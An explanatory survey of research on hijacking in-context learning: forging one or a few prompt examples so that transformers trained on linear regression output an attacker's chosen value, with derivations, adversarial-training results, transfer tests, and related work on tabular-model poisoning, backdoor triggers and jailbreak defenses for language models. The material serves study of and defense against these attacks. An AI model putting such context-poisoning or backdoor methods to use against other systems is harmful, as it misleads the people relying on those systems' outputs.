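# Hijacking attacks on transformers that learn linear regression in context

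## Linear regression in the prompt, and what it means to hijack it

A hijacking attack on in-context learning changes the worked examples in a model's prompt so that the model gives a specific answer the attacker has chosen. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that these attacks succeed against transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) that have learned to do linear regression from examples. Changing one example is enough to make the simplest transformer output any number the attacker wants, and larger transformers require changing one or a few.

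In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives translation as an example. After "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model completes the line with "dog", although the prompt never states that the task is French to English. This ability lets one trained model do many tasks, but it is hard to explain. A language model's training data already contain a lot of French and English, so the model may learn nothing new from the two examples and only use them to identify a skill it already has. With ordinary text, researchers cannot easily tell whether a model is learning a task or recalling it.

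### The regression task

Linear regression makes the question easier to settle because researchers can generate as many new tasks as they like and know the right answer to each. Every prompt is built from a hidden weight vector w, a list of 20 random numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Each in-context example is a pair (x, y), where the feature vector x is another 20 random numbers from the same distribution and the label is the weighted sum y = w·x, with no noise. In the experiments of Anwar and colleagues, a prompt contains 40 such pairs followed by a query, which is a feature vector x_query without its label. The right answer is w·x_query. Each prompt has a new w, so the model has to work out the answer from the examples.

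Garg and colleagues, who introduced the 20-dimensional version of this task, checked that their transformer was not simply recalling weight vectors from training. Training used about 32 million weight vectors, and they calculated that even the best match among these would give an expected error of around 0.2 on a new prompt. With 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.0006.

The transformer can be compared with methods statisticians have long used for this problem. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard formula for the line or plane that minimizes squared error on the examples, is the best possible estimator here and reaches zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer of Garg and colleagues stayed close to OLS, with an error of 0.02 at 20 examples. A much cruder method, which averages the products of each label with its features, did far worse in their comparison. This method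 amounts to one step of gradient descent from a starting guess of zero.

Twenty noise-free examples determine w, so a prompt of 40 contains twice as many as needed. If an attacker alters one example or a few, the rest still fit only one w. The prompt therefore still contains enough information for the right answer, and if the attack works anyway, the fault lies in the procedure the model has learned.

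Theorists choose this task because it is artificial. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, points out that nobody fully understands the conditions under which in-context learning emerges in large models, but that one can derive exact formulas for the error when a simple enough model performs linear regression. Researchers still use this approach. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists a paper on scaling laws for in-context regression at ICLR 2026.

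### Two kinds of transformer

Anwar and colleagues attack a very small transformer that they can analyze with algebra and a family of more realistic ones that they can only test. Both rely on attention layers, which compute a score for every pair of positions in the input. An attention layer normally uses the softmax function to turn these scores into proportions that sum to one, then mixes the contents of the positions in those proportions.

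The linear transformer consists of a single attention layer without the softmax, so the raw scores do the mixing. Each example enters as one column, with the 20 features on top and the label underneath. The query forms the last column and has a zero where its label should be. For N examples, these columns make up a matrix E, and the layer computes

f(E) = E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / N

Here the weight matrix W_KQ produces the scores, and the matrix W_PV determines what each column contributes to the mixture. The model's prediction is the number in the bottom right corner of the result, where the zero was. Nothing in the input marks a column's position, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the prediction. The model has only two matrices to train, which makes it simple enough to analyze its training mathematically. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) did this in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear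 Models In-Context*, and the theorem on single altered examples builds directly on their analysis.

The GPT-2-style transformers keep the softmax and stack several layers. They have the same architecture as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but Anwar and colleagues trained them from scratch on regression prompts rather than text, closely following the recipe of Garg and colleagues. Features and labels alternate along the sequence (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on), with each label padded with zeros to the length of a feature vector. A learned linear map then turns each item into a vector of 256 numbers. Each position uses information only from earlier positions and has a learned position embedding, so the order of the examples can matter.

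The standard model in the attack experiments has 8 layers and about 6.4 million parameters. Others range from 2 layers (1.7 million parameters) to 16 (12.7 million). Training took 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. The problems started with five dimensions and gained one every 5,000 steps until they had 20. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and each performs only linear regression.

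Results about the linear transformer sometimes apply to models with softmax. Letey calculated that a linear-attention model switches abruptly from relying on its training tasks to handling new ones once the number of distinct training tasks reaches the number of dimensions, and found a similarly sharp change in a softmax transformer. This is encouraging for using linear models to study softmax ones, but it concerns accuracy on ordinary prompts. Two models can agree closely on those prompts and still respond differently to a manipulated one, so Anwar and colleagues had to test the attacks on each kind of model.

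### The attack

To hijack either model, the attacker chooses a target value, y_bad, and alters in-context examples so that the model outputs y_bad for the unchanged query. A feature attack changes only x, a label attack changes only y, and a joint attack changes both. When x has 20 dimensions, the attacker can adjust 20 numbers per example in a feature attack, one in a label attack, and 21 in a joint attack.

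A k-example attack also limits the attacker to changing at most k examples. (The paper calls these "tokens", although each example takes up two positions in the GPT-2-style models.) The numbers in those examples can change by any amount, so an altered example can look quite unlike its neighbors. This makes the attacker stronger than in much work on image classifiers, where changes must usually be too small for a person to notice.

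For their tests on trained models, Anwar and colleagues set the target with a formula:

y_bad = (1 − α) w·x_query + α w_perp·x_query

The vector w_perp is a second weight vector perpendicular to w, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The right-hand side equals ((1 − α) w + α w_perp)·x_query, so the target is always the correct answer to a regression problem whose weight vector is the sum in parentheses. At α = 0 this is the original problem, and there is nothing to attack. As α grows, the target fits the clean examples less and less. At α = 1 it depends on w_perp alone. Because the query's features are independent normal variables and the two vectors are perpendicular, the correct answer to the original problem then gives no information about the target.

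A case with two features and three examples can be checked by hand. Let w = (2, 1), w_perp = (−1, 2) and x_query = (2, −1). The right answer is 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3. The target is (−1)·2 + 2·(−1) = −4 at α = 1 and −0.5 at α = 0.5. The table below uses OLS in place of the transformer, and the attacker may alter only the first example.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Third example | Weights fitted by OLS | Output for the query |
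|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) → 2 | (0, 1) → 1 | (1, 1) → 3 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Label attack | (1, 0) → −2.2 | (0, 1) → 1 | (1, 1) → 3 | (−0.8, 2.4) | −4 |
| Feature attack | (−1, −0.5) → 2 | (0, 1) → 1 | (1, 1) → 3 | (−1, 2) | −4 |

Anyone who trusted the second and third examples could still recover the true weights from them. The second example shows that the second weight is 1, and the third then shows that the first weight is 2. But OLS does not distinguish true examples from false ones. It chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error over all the examples, so the attacker only has to work out which false example makes those weights predict −4. In the feature attack, the fitted weights equal w_perp.

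Anwar and colleagues score attacks with two error measures. Ground-truth error is the mean squared distance between the model's output under attack and the right answer. Targeted attack error is the mean squared distance between that output and the target value, so a low figure means the attack succeeded. Both altered prompts in the table have a ground-truth error of (−4 − 3)² = 49 and a targeted attack error of 0. If an attack had instead pushed the output to 10, the ground-truth error would still be 49, but the targeted attack error would be 196. Ground-truth error alone therefore doesn't show whether the attacker controlled the output or only made it wrong. Anwar and colleagues average their results over 1,000 prompts for each of three models, which differ only in the random numbers training started from.

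### Hijacking elsewhere, and the history of the paper

Hijacking in this sense is narrower than jailbreaking, in which the attacker wants a model to break its safety rules and any forbidden output will do. The tests in Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, show how much the standard of success differs. When they tried to force a chosen sentence out of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, they counted only an exact match. For a jailbreak, it was enough that the model made a "reasonable" effort to carry out the harmful request. (They use "hijack" more broadly and count jailbreaks as one type.)

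Researchers had also hijacked language models by 2023. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Qiang, Zhou and Zhu (2023) appended short strings of text to the in-context examples. Bailey and colleagues used slightly altered images, and every type of attack they tried succeeded more than 80% of the time. These attacks showed that hijacking works on models people actually use, but not why it works. Regression makes that question easier to study because the candidate algorithms are known.

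*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar phrase, "context hijacking", to mean something different, which is that factually correct examples mislead a model.

Anwar and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on arXiv in November 2024. In August 2025 they revised and retitled it, and changed the names of the x-, y- and z-attacks to feature, label and joint attacks. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published the paper the same year and announced a Featured Certification for it in its digest of August 10 (TMLR, 2025).

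Both versions cover the attacks and adversarial training (training a model on attacked prompts to make it more robust), but the revision also gives more weight to what the attacks reveal about the algorithm inside the model. Its abstract presents the comparison of transformers with each other and with classical methods as a second main contribution. The reasoning is that two models running the same algorithm should give the same output on the same altered prompt. When an attack built against one model fails on another, as it often did between the larger transformers, the two probably compute their answers differently, even if they are equally accurate on clean prompts.

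## Why one altered example controls a linear transformer

Training leaves the linear transformer with a very simple rule. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) proved that for a prompt with M examples, its prediction is

prediction = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · W x_query)

where the sum runs over the examples and W is a 20-by-20 matrix of learned weights. Each example contributes its label multiplied by a score for how well its features line up with the query. The model adds up these contributions and divides by M. An attacker who can set one contribution freely can therefore set the total.

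### One step of gradient descent

The layer could in principle compute more than this. Its full formula, multiplied out, contains products of features with features, products of labels with features, and squared labels. Zhang and colleagues studied training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on an unlimited supply of regression problems, from a particular choice of starting weights. In this setup, the weights that would bring in the feature-feature products and the squared labels start at zero and stay there, so only the products of labels with features remain.

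This leaves the single step of gradient descent from zero described in the previous section. The average (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ gives the direction in which the squared error falls fastest, and the matrix W sets the step size. Because W can stretch some directions more than others, researchers call this preconditioned gradient descent.

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues worked out the best possible W for a single layer. When the features are independent standard normal variables, it is the identity matrix divided by (N − 1)/N + (d + 2)/N, where N is the number of examples in a training prompt and d is the number of features. With N = 40 and d = 20, the divisor is 1.525, so W multiplies the query by about 0.656. According to Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches this optimum.

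The factor is below one because an average over 40 examples is a noisy estimate of the true weights, and shrinking the estimate reduces the noise. Even with this shrinkage, the formula implies an expected squared error of about 6.9 on clean prompts, where the labels have a variance of 20.

### Solving for the false example

Anwar and colleagues turn the formula into an attack in their Theorem 4.1. For any prompt and any target value y_bad, an attacker can replace any single example with a false one, (x_adv, y_adv), so that the model outputs exactly y_bad. The attacker can draw the features x_adv at random from the usual distribution and solve for the label y_adv, or fix any nonzero label and solve for the features, so either the features or the label can look normal.

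The proof takes a few lines. Let R be the sum of yᵢ (xᵢ · W x_query) over the examples the attacker leaves alone. The output after the attack is then

[y_adv (x_adv · W x_query) + R] / M

Setting this equal to y_bad and rearranging gives the condition that every successful attack must meet:

y_adv (x_adv · W x_query) = M y_bad − R

For a label attack, the attacker divides by the term in parentheses:

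y_adv = (M y_bad − R) / (x_adv · W x_query)

For a feature attack, the attacker points x_adv in the direction of W x_query and chooses its length to fit:

x_adv = W x_query · (M y_bad − R) / (y_adv |W x_query|²)

These divisions fail only if a denominator is zero. In the label attack, that would require x_adv to be perpendicular to W x_query, which has probability zero for a randomly drawn vector. In the feature attack, W x_query would have to be zero. Zhang and colleagues showed that W never becomes the zero matrix, so this also has probability zero for a random query. The theorem therefore holds with probability 1.

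The weakness is also present throughout training, including at the start, because the unwanted terms are always absent and W is never zero. Further training changes W, and so the size of the false example needed, but cannot remove the weakness.

The attacker needs to know the model's weights, the other examples and the query. The theorem also assumes an idealized form of training. To check that the attack works without this assumption, Anwar and colleagues trained linear transformers with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and attacked them with the two formulas. The targeted attack error was near zero for every value of α. But the same altered prompts failed to steer GPT-2-style models to the target.

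### How far the example has to move

The theorem allows a change of any size. Putting the experimental settings into the formulas shows how large the change has to be.

Suppose the other 39 examples leave the output 4.47 short of the target. That is one standard deviation of a label (the square root of 20), and also the typical length of a feature vector. With W equal to 0.656 times the identity, the condition becomes

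y_adv (x_adv · x_query) = 40 × 4.47 / 0.656 ≈ 273

In an ordinary example, the label and the dot product with the query are each around 4.47 in size, so their product is around 20. The false example needs a product 13.6 times as large. The table shows several ways to reach that product for a query of typical length. These figures come from the formulas, not from experiments.

| False example | Label | Length of x_adv | x_adv · x_query |
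|---|---|---|---|
| Label attack, typical features | 61 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Feature attack, typical label | 4.47 | 13.6 | 61 |
| Copy of the query with a false label | 13.6 | 4.47 | 20 |
| Joint attack, change shared equally | 7.8 | 7.8 | 34.9 |

The label attack needs a label of 61, or 13.6 standard deviations, which would be easy to spot. An attacker who can choose which of the 40 examples to alter can usually reduce the label to about 26 by picking one that lines up well with the query. The feature attack leaves the label looking normal but needs a feature vector three times the usual length. This would also be easy to spot, because random 20-dimensional vectors vary little in length.

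Changing both the features and the label takes a smaller change than altering only one. A copy of the query has ordinary features and needs a label of only three standard deviations. Splitting the change equally between features and label gives an unremarkable label of 7.8, but the feature vector is still 1.75 times its typical length.

### Why the other examples offer no protection

The 39 unaltered examples still determine the right answer, but the linear transformer does not use this fact. The weight it gives to a label depends only on that example's features and the query, not on whether the label fits the rest of the prompt. A label of 61 therefore gets the same weight as an ordinary label would. Anwar and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this inability to identify and remove outliers.

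OLS is far more accurate on clean prompts, but one altered example can control it too. Its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend on the features of the examples and the query. In the three-example table of the previous section, the first label has a weight of 5/3, so lowering it by 4.2 lowers the output by 7, from 3 to −4. With 40 examples and 20 features, the typical weight on a label is about 0.16 in OLS and 0.07 in the linear transformer. OLS is therefore typically easier to hijack through a label, since shifting the output by 4.47 takes a label change of about 28, compared with 61 in the linear transformer.

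A failed search for a suitable label does not prove that a prompt is safe, because such a label exists unless its weight is exactly zero. When Anwar and colleagues attacked OLS with 1,000 steps of gradient-based search, attacks on a single label did much worse than attacks on a single feature vector. At their learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent on a label with a weight of 0.16 would close only about 40% of the gap between the prediction and the attacker's target in 1,000 steps.

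A method that resists the attack has to decide which examples to trust. This is easy with one false example in noise-free data, because the method can leave out each of the 40 examples in turn and check whether the remaining 39 fit a single weight vector exactly. But there are 9,880 ways to leave out three examples and more than 18 million ways to leave out seven. With noisy labels, no subset fits exactly, so it also becomes unclear how to tell when the false examples have been removed.

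Statisticians have found efficient algorithms for this problem only recently. Anwar and colleagues, who date most of the progress to the last decade, cite methods that tolerate corrupted labels from 2015 onward and methods that tolerate corruption of both features and labels from 2018 onward. Researchers designed each method by hand for a particular setting. A single linear attention layer cannot carry out such a method because it cannot compare the examples' errors and drop some of them.

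### When the attacker cannot change examples freely

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, raise the main objection to the theorem, which is that it lets the attacker move an example anywhere in real space, while an attacker who writes a real prompt must choose from a limited set of tokens or characters. They instead analyze an attack on linear transformers that can move each feature vector by at most a fixed distance.

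A single example can produce any output only if the attacker's changes are unbounded. Suppose the attacker may use labels up to three standard deviations and feature vectors of ordinary length. By the formula, with the trained W held fixed, one example can then contribute at most about 176/M, which is 4.4 in a prompt of 40 examples and 0.44 in a prompt of 400. An attacker who may alter a fixed share of the examples can contribute the same total at any prompt length.

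The objection is strong for language models, whose vocabulary is finite, but weaker for models that take in raw numbers, such as sensor readings or financial records. An attacker can enter a label of 61 into those models unless other software checks for implausible values.

### Softmax attention changes the calculation

The 1/M argument does not apply to softmax attention, which gives each example a share of a fixed total weight. An example that scores much higher than the rest can take a large share in a prompt of any length, and one with a low score gets almost nothing. A softmax model's predictions might therefore barely change when many examples are bad but still change greatly because of a single well-placed one, and experiments have found both effects.

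Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, compared how well different models tolerate many bad examples. The task was classification into two classes. Some examples in each prompt contained an extra pattern, and their labels were unreliable. The models also saw such outliers during training, so they had a chance to learn to ignore them. With outliers at random positions, three-layer transformers reached these accuracies:

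| Share of outliers in the prompt | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 95.6% |

Li and colleagues mainly study Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Its one-layer form computes its prediction with the same sum as linear attention, except that a "gate" multiplies each example's contribution by a number between 0 and 1. They proved that training on outliers drives this number close to zero for examples that contain them. The linear transformer has no such filter. But the test outliers had to resemble those from training, and nobody optimized them to produce a chosen answer, so the results do not show that softmax or gating would stop a hijacking attack.

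Tests on tabular foundation models give similar results for untargeted attacks, which aim to cause errors in general rather than a particular answer. These models read a table of labeled rows as their prompt and predict the label of a new row. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested one of the best known, TabPFNv2, on 24 classification datasets. Flipping the labels of the most central rows lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from 88.2%. The most damaging change they tried on this model, which reweighted the directions in which the data vary most and least, lowered it by 8.3 points.

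Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, show that such averages are a poor measure of vulnerability to targeted attacks. On a dataset of network traffic, relabeling malicious rows as benign at a rate of 10% left a later version, TabPFN-2.5, with 99.6% accuracy and a second model, TabICL, with 99.2%. They then marked 10 of the 2,000 rows with an artificial pattern and labeled them benign. When malicious traffic carried the same pattern, TabPFN-2.5 classified about 96% of it as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. This is a backdoor rather than a hijacking attack in the sense used here, because the attacker must also alter the query.

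*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, November 2026) reports an experiment much closer to Theorem 4.1. Alparslan left the query unchanged and replaced one row of the table with a copy of the query carrying the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, with tables of up to 2,400 rows, this single row flipped 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies flipped 94% and 97%. The attacker did not need to know the models' weights. Copies with the correct label had almost no harmful effect, so the false label was responsible. Accuracy on other queries hardly changed. However, the task has only two possible answers, and flipping between them is much easier than forcing a model to output an arbitrary number.

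This result shows that softmax models can depart far from the 1/M rule. TabPFN's last step is a weighted vote among the rows. In the cases where one copy flipped the prediction, that copy received 31% of the vote on average, while an equal share among 2,400 rows would be 0.04%. Genuine rows with the wrong label received another 45%, about four times their share before the attack. The copy had therefore changed the weight given to genuine rows, which cannot happen in the linear transformer, where each row contributes separately. A logistic regression trained on the same altered tables changed its prediction in only 1.8% of cases, probably because it fits a few coefficients to all the rows, and a single row with a bounded label has little influence on them.

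Alparslan argues that the tabular models' predictions are sound given the forged data, since no single row could be better evidence about the query than an exact copy of it. That argument is reasonable for real tables, where similar cases often have different outcomes, but it fails for noise-free regression, where the 39 true examples are enough to prove the altered one false.

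## Attacking GPT-2-style transformers and training them to resist

The false examples that hijack a linear transformer make a GPT-2-style model's answers much less accurate, but do not bring them near the target value. With several layers of softmax attention, there is no short equation to solve for examples that would. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) therefore searched for them by gradient descent in *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression*, the first version of their paper. Altering one feature vector was enough to bring the output of an 8-layer model very close to the target.

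### Searching for false examples

The attacker picks k of the 40 examples at random and sets the numbers under attack to zero. Gradient descent then adjusts those numbers to reduce the squared distance between the model's output and the target, while the model's weights stay fixed. This takes 100 steps, with a step size of 1 for features and 100 for labels, which Anwar and colleagues chose because they gave the best results within that limit. Smaller step sizes were slower, and adding momentum, a common way to speed up gradient descent, made no real difference. As in Theorem 4.1, the attacker needs the model's weights.

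For scale, a rough calculation gives a targeted attack error of about 40 at α = 1 for a model that ignores the false examples and answers correctly. This is because the right answer and the target each have a variance of about 20 if both weight vectors have the typical length. The same model would have an error of about 10 at α = 0.5 and 0.4 at α = 0.1, because the target lies closer to the right answer.

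At α = 1, a feature attack on one example brought this error close to zero. Label attacks generally had to change several examples to do the same. Joint attacks did slightly better than feature attacks, mainly when the attacker could change only one example. The pattern was similar at the two smaller values of α.

### Why labels look harder to attack

Altering one label is enough to hijack the linear transformer, but single-label attacks did poorly on the GPT-2-style models. These models may have learned to give less weight to a label that does not fit the others, although single-label attacks also did poorly in the gradient search on OLS, which does not discount such labels.

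In fact, the label attack should be the stronger one against OLS. If 39 true examples determine the weights w and the attacker adds a false example (x_adv, y_adv), the prediction moves by

shift = (y_adv − w·x_adv) (x_query · S⁻¹x_adv) / (1 + x_adv · S⁻¹x_adv)

where S is the sum of the matrices xxᵀ over the true examples. Raising y_adv increases the shift without limit. Lengthening x_adv does not, because x_adv enters the denominator twice as well as the numerator. For typical prompts, the formula implies that one altered feature vector can only bring the output to within about 15 of half the right answer, on either side. That still covers nearly all targets, whose standard deviation is about 4.5. Because a label has no such limit, the search is at fault when the label attack fails on OLS.

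A limited search probably also explains part of the gap in the transformers, but not all of it. Anwar and colleagues tuned the step size for the transformers' label attacks, and it was 10,000 times as large as the one for OLS. The GPT-2 architecture also rescales the vector at each position before each attention layer. Beyond some point, a larger label may therefore have little further effect, and some targets may be impossible to reach by changing a single label. Because a label is one number, trying a wide range of values would take little compute and would distinguish between these explanations.

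### Depth and context length

Anwar and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with 2 to 16 layers and found no consistent gain in robustness. They varied only the depth, so the experiment does not show what happens when networks are also wider or trained on more data.

Longer prompts improved robustness when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but robustness was about the same at every length when the attacker could alter a fixed share. Doubling the number of examples is therefore a useful defense only if the attacker cannot also double the number of altered ones. The same is true of the linear transformer when changes are bounded, but it need not be true of softmax attention, so it had to be tested experimentally.

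Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that deeper models are more robust to context hijacking. Their first example uses the GPT-2 language models themselves, which normally complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" is repeated often enough at the start of the prompt, they output "basketball" instead. The switch took 2 repetitions for the 12-layer model, 8 for the 24-layer model and 11 for the 36-layer model. The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so depth is not the only difference between them.

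Li and colleagues studied linear transformers on a classification task to isolate the effect of depth. The label of x is the sign of w·x, and the hidden vectors w cluster around a common direction, so a trained model can make a good guess without any examples. The test prompts contain only copies of one misleading example, which lies on the boundary between the two classes, near the query, and has the opposite label to the query. The example counts as correct because a point just across the boundary does have that label.

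A linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on its examples, starting from the guess it learned in training. With more layers, the best step size is smaller, and the misleading examples pull the model less far from that guess. Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error rate that falls as

(1 − a/L)^L

rises. Here a grows with the number of misleading examples and shrinks as the training prompts get longer. If a is 0.5, for instance, the expression equals 0.50 for one layer, 0.56 for two and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. More than half of the possible gain comes from the second layer, and the smallest GPT-2-style model that Anwar and colleagues attacked already had two.

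The more important difference is that a model can resist the attack in the classification task by relying on its initial guess, whereas in the regression task the hidden weights average zero, so a model that ignores its examples has no useful guess to rely on. The attacker in the regression task also tailors the false examples to the particular model and can give them wrong labels. Greater depth may well help against misleading but true examples without helping against optimized false ones.

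### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a short gradient search alters k examples in each ordinary prompt to push the current model toward a false target. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answers despite the altered examples. As the weights change, the search has to find new alterations that work against the updated model.

Anwar and colleagues trained with k = 1 and k = 3. To save time, they used 5 attack steps per prompt instead of 100. They also chose targets differently, by drawing a new random weight vector for each task and multiplying it by the query.

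Adversarial training followed one of two schedules. Adversarial pretraining used attacked prompts from the start, for 500,000 steps. Adversarial fine-tuning began with 500,000 ordinary steps and added 100,000 steps on attacked prompts. If one attack step takes about as much compute as one training step, each adversarial step takes six times as much as an ordinary one. Pretraining then takes as much compute as 3 million ordinary steps, and fine-tuning as much as 1.1 million. For someone who already has an ordinary model, fine-tuning adds the equivalent of only 600,000 ordinary steps. Fine-tuning gave about as much robustness as adversarial pretraining, so there was little reason to use the longer schedule.

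Both schedules made models clearly more robust to the kind of attack they had trained on, especially feature attacks. Training on three altered examples also gave substantial protection when the attacker altered seven, with the best results for models trained against feature or joint attacks.

Protection against other kinds of attack was weaker:

| Trained against | Label attacks | Feature attacks | Joint attacks |
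|---|---|---|---|
| Label attacks | Significant gain, especially with k = 3 | Modest gain | Modest gain |
| Feature attacks | Modest gain | Large gain | Significant gain |

Training on feature attacks unsurprisingly works well against joint attacks, since 20 of the 21 numbers in a joint attack are features. A defender who expects only altered labels would still be fairly vulnerable to an attacker who could also alter features.

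Making a model robust often lowers its accuracy on clean data. Here, training against label attacks lowered it moderately, while training against feature or joint attacks lowered it very little, possibly because false features are easier to detect than false labels. Random 20-dimensional vectors have similar lengths, so a model can learn to discount an unusually short or long one without affecting ordinary prompts. Ordinary labels vary widely, so a model that relies less on labels to resist false ones will also make less use of true ones.

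These gains were measured against one kind of attack and may not hold against others. The test attacks took more steps than the training attacks and used different targets, but they relied on the same gradient search from the same starting point. Such a search can fail because the model's gradients have become uninformative, even though false examples that would hijack the model still exist. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, describes adversarial training as one of the most reliable defenses, but notes that stronger attacks have broken many others that at first seemed to work. A harder test would start the search from many points and let the attacker choose which examples to alter, instead of picking them at random.

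### Why training on a few altered examples can protect against more

Fu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why training can protect a model against attacks that alter more examples than those it trained on, though they study a different attack, on a linear transformer. Their attacker adds M examples to the end of a prompt that already has N, and can move each added feature vector by at most a distance ε. The attacker doesn't change the labels, and the attack is untargeted.

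The exact training problem is hard to solve, so they minimized an upper bound on the error instead. For independent standard normal features, the solution again sets the learned matrix W to a multiple c of the identity:

c = 1 / [(N + M + 1 + d)/(N + M) + ε²dM²/(N + M)²]

With no altered examples, the formula gives 0.656, the same as ordinary training. The last term grows roughly as M², so training on more altered examples shrinks every prediction toward zero. The table shows the formula's results for N = 40, d = 20 and ε = 4.47, the typical length of a feature vector. The errors are for clean prompts with 40 examples.

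| Altered examples in training | c | Expected squared error on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 0.097 | 16.4 |

This shrinking explains why training on a few altered examples can protect against attacks that alter more. If the attacker alters M_test examples, the squared damage grows roughly with M_test² × c². Once the last term in the formula dominates, c falls in proportion to 1/M_train², where M_train is the number of examples altered in training. The squared damage is then proportional to M_test²/M_train⁴, which is the fourth power of √M_test/M_train. Fu and colleagues proved a bound on the error that depends on this ratio. If an attacker alters four times as many examples, doubling the number altered in training keeps the bound at the same order of magnitude.

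For an attack on seven examples, the ratio is 0.88 after training on three altered examples and 2.65 after training on one. This fits the finding that training on three helped against seven, but the bound is a limited explanation. It includes a term proportional to d, and a model that always answers zero has an error of the same size, so a small ratio does not show that the model's answers are useful. Shrinking also raises the clean error, by more than half in the linear transformer trained on three altered examples, whereas feature-attack training reduced the GPT-2-style models' accuracy very little. Those models probably learned to discount suspicious examples, which a single linear attention layer cannot do.

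The bound also depends on the limit ε. Without that limit, Theorem 4.1 still applies to the adversarially trained linear transformer, because c is never zero. At c = 0.291, the combined effect of the false example's label and features has to be only 2.3 times as large as before to move the output by the same amount.

### Tests on language models

Fu and colleagues tested their ratio on five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks appended text to harmful requests to make the models comply. This text was 5 to 50 tokens long during training and 5 to 120 during testing. Fu and colleagues checked whether attacks succeeded more often when √M_test/M_train was higher, where M is now the length of the added text.

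The correlation was above 0.7 on all five models for GCG, the attack also used in training. Training on attacks of only 20 tokens cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even for attacks of 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens.

The correlation often did not hold for attacks that were not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for the BEAST attack and zero for GCQ, and neither result was statistically significant. Fu and colleagues suggest that training against one attack may not prepare a model for others, though success rates in these cases stayed at or below 50%. The correlation was also missing on most models for two other attacks, AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, because training had reduced their success almost to zero, leaving little variation to explain.

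Even the strong correlations do not confirm the square root. Longer attacks are generally more effective and training on longer attacks generally gives more protection, so success would probably also correlate with the plain ratio M_test/M_train. The length of the training attacks mattered much less for PAIR, an attack that does not append text in this way. Its success rate against Vicuna fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token attacks, and was 42% with 20 tokens and 55% with 50.

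In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) proved a related bound for training that perturbs a model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of its text. They used the bound to design a method that improved the balance between safety and usefulness on about four of the six language models they tested. Kumano extended the single-layer analysis in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, proving that deep enough linear transformers can learn to classify altered queries with the best achievable robustness on new tasks. This result requires clean in-context examples, so it does not cover hijacking attacks that alter them.

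## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Anwar and colleagues tested whether prompts that hijack one model also hijack another. If a prompt works on only one of them, the two compute different functions. Attacks transferred well between small GPT-2-style transformers but poorly between larger ones. They also transferred poorly between GPT-2-style transformers and either the linear transformer or OLS.

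An attack transfers here only if the second model also outputs the target value, which is much harder to achieve than a wrong answer. For example, a false label that moves the linear transformer's output by 4.47, to the target, would typically move the OLS prediction by about 10, because OLS gives each label more weight. The OLS prediction would be wrong, but it would miss the target. Targeted attacks on image classifiers also transfer less often than untargeted ones.

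### Attacks between transformers

Anwar and colleagues first tested transfer between models that had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They altered three feature vectors in each prompt to hijack one model, then gave the altered prompts to another. The attacks transferred quite well between 3-layer models and between 6-layer models, but progressively worse as depth increased. Attacks that altered the labels of seven examples followed the same pattern.

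The second test compared models of different depths, with one randomly chosen source and one randomly chosen target for each pair of depths. Attacks transferred better among small and medium models, while attacks from the largest models transferred poorly to every other size. This test cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the seed because it used only one pair of models per combination.

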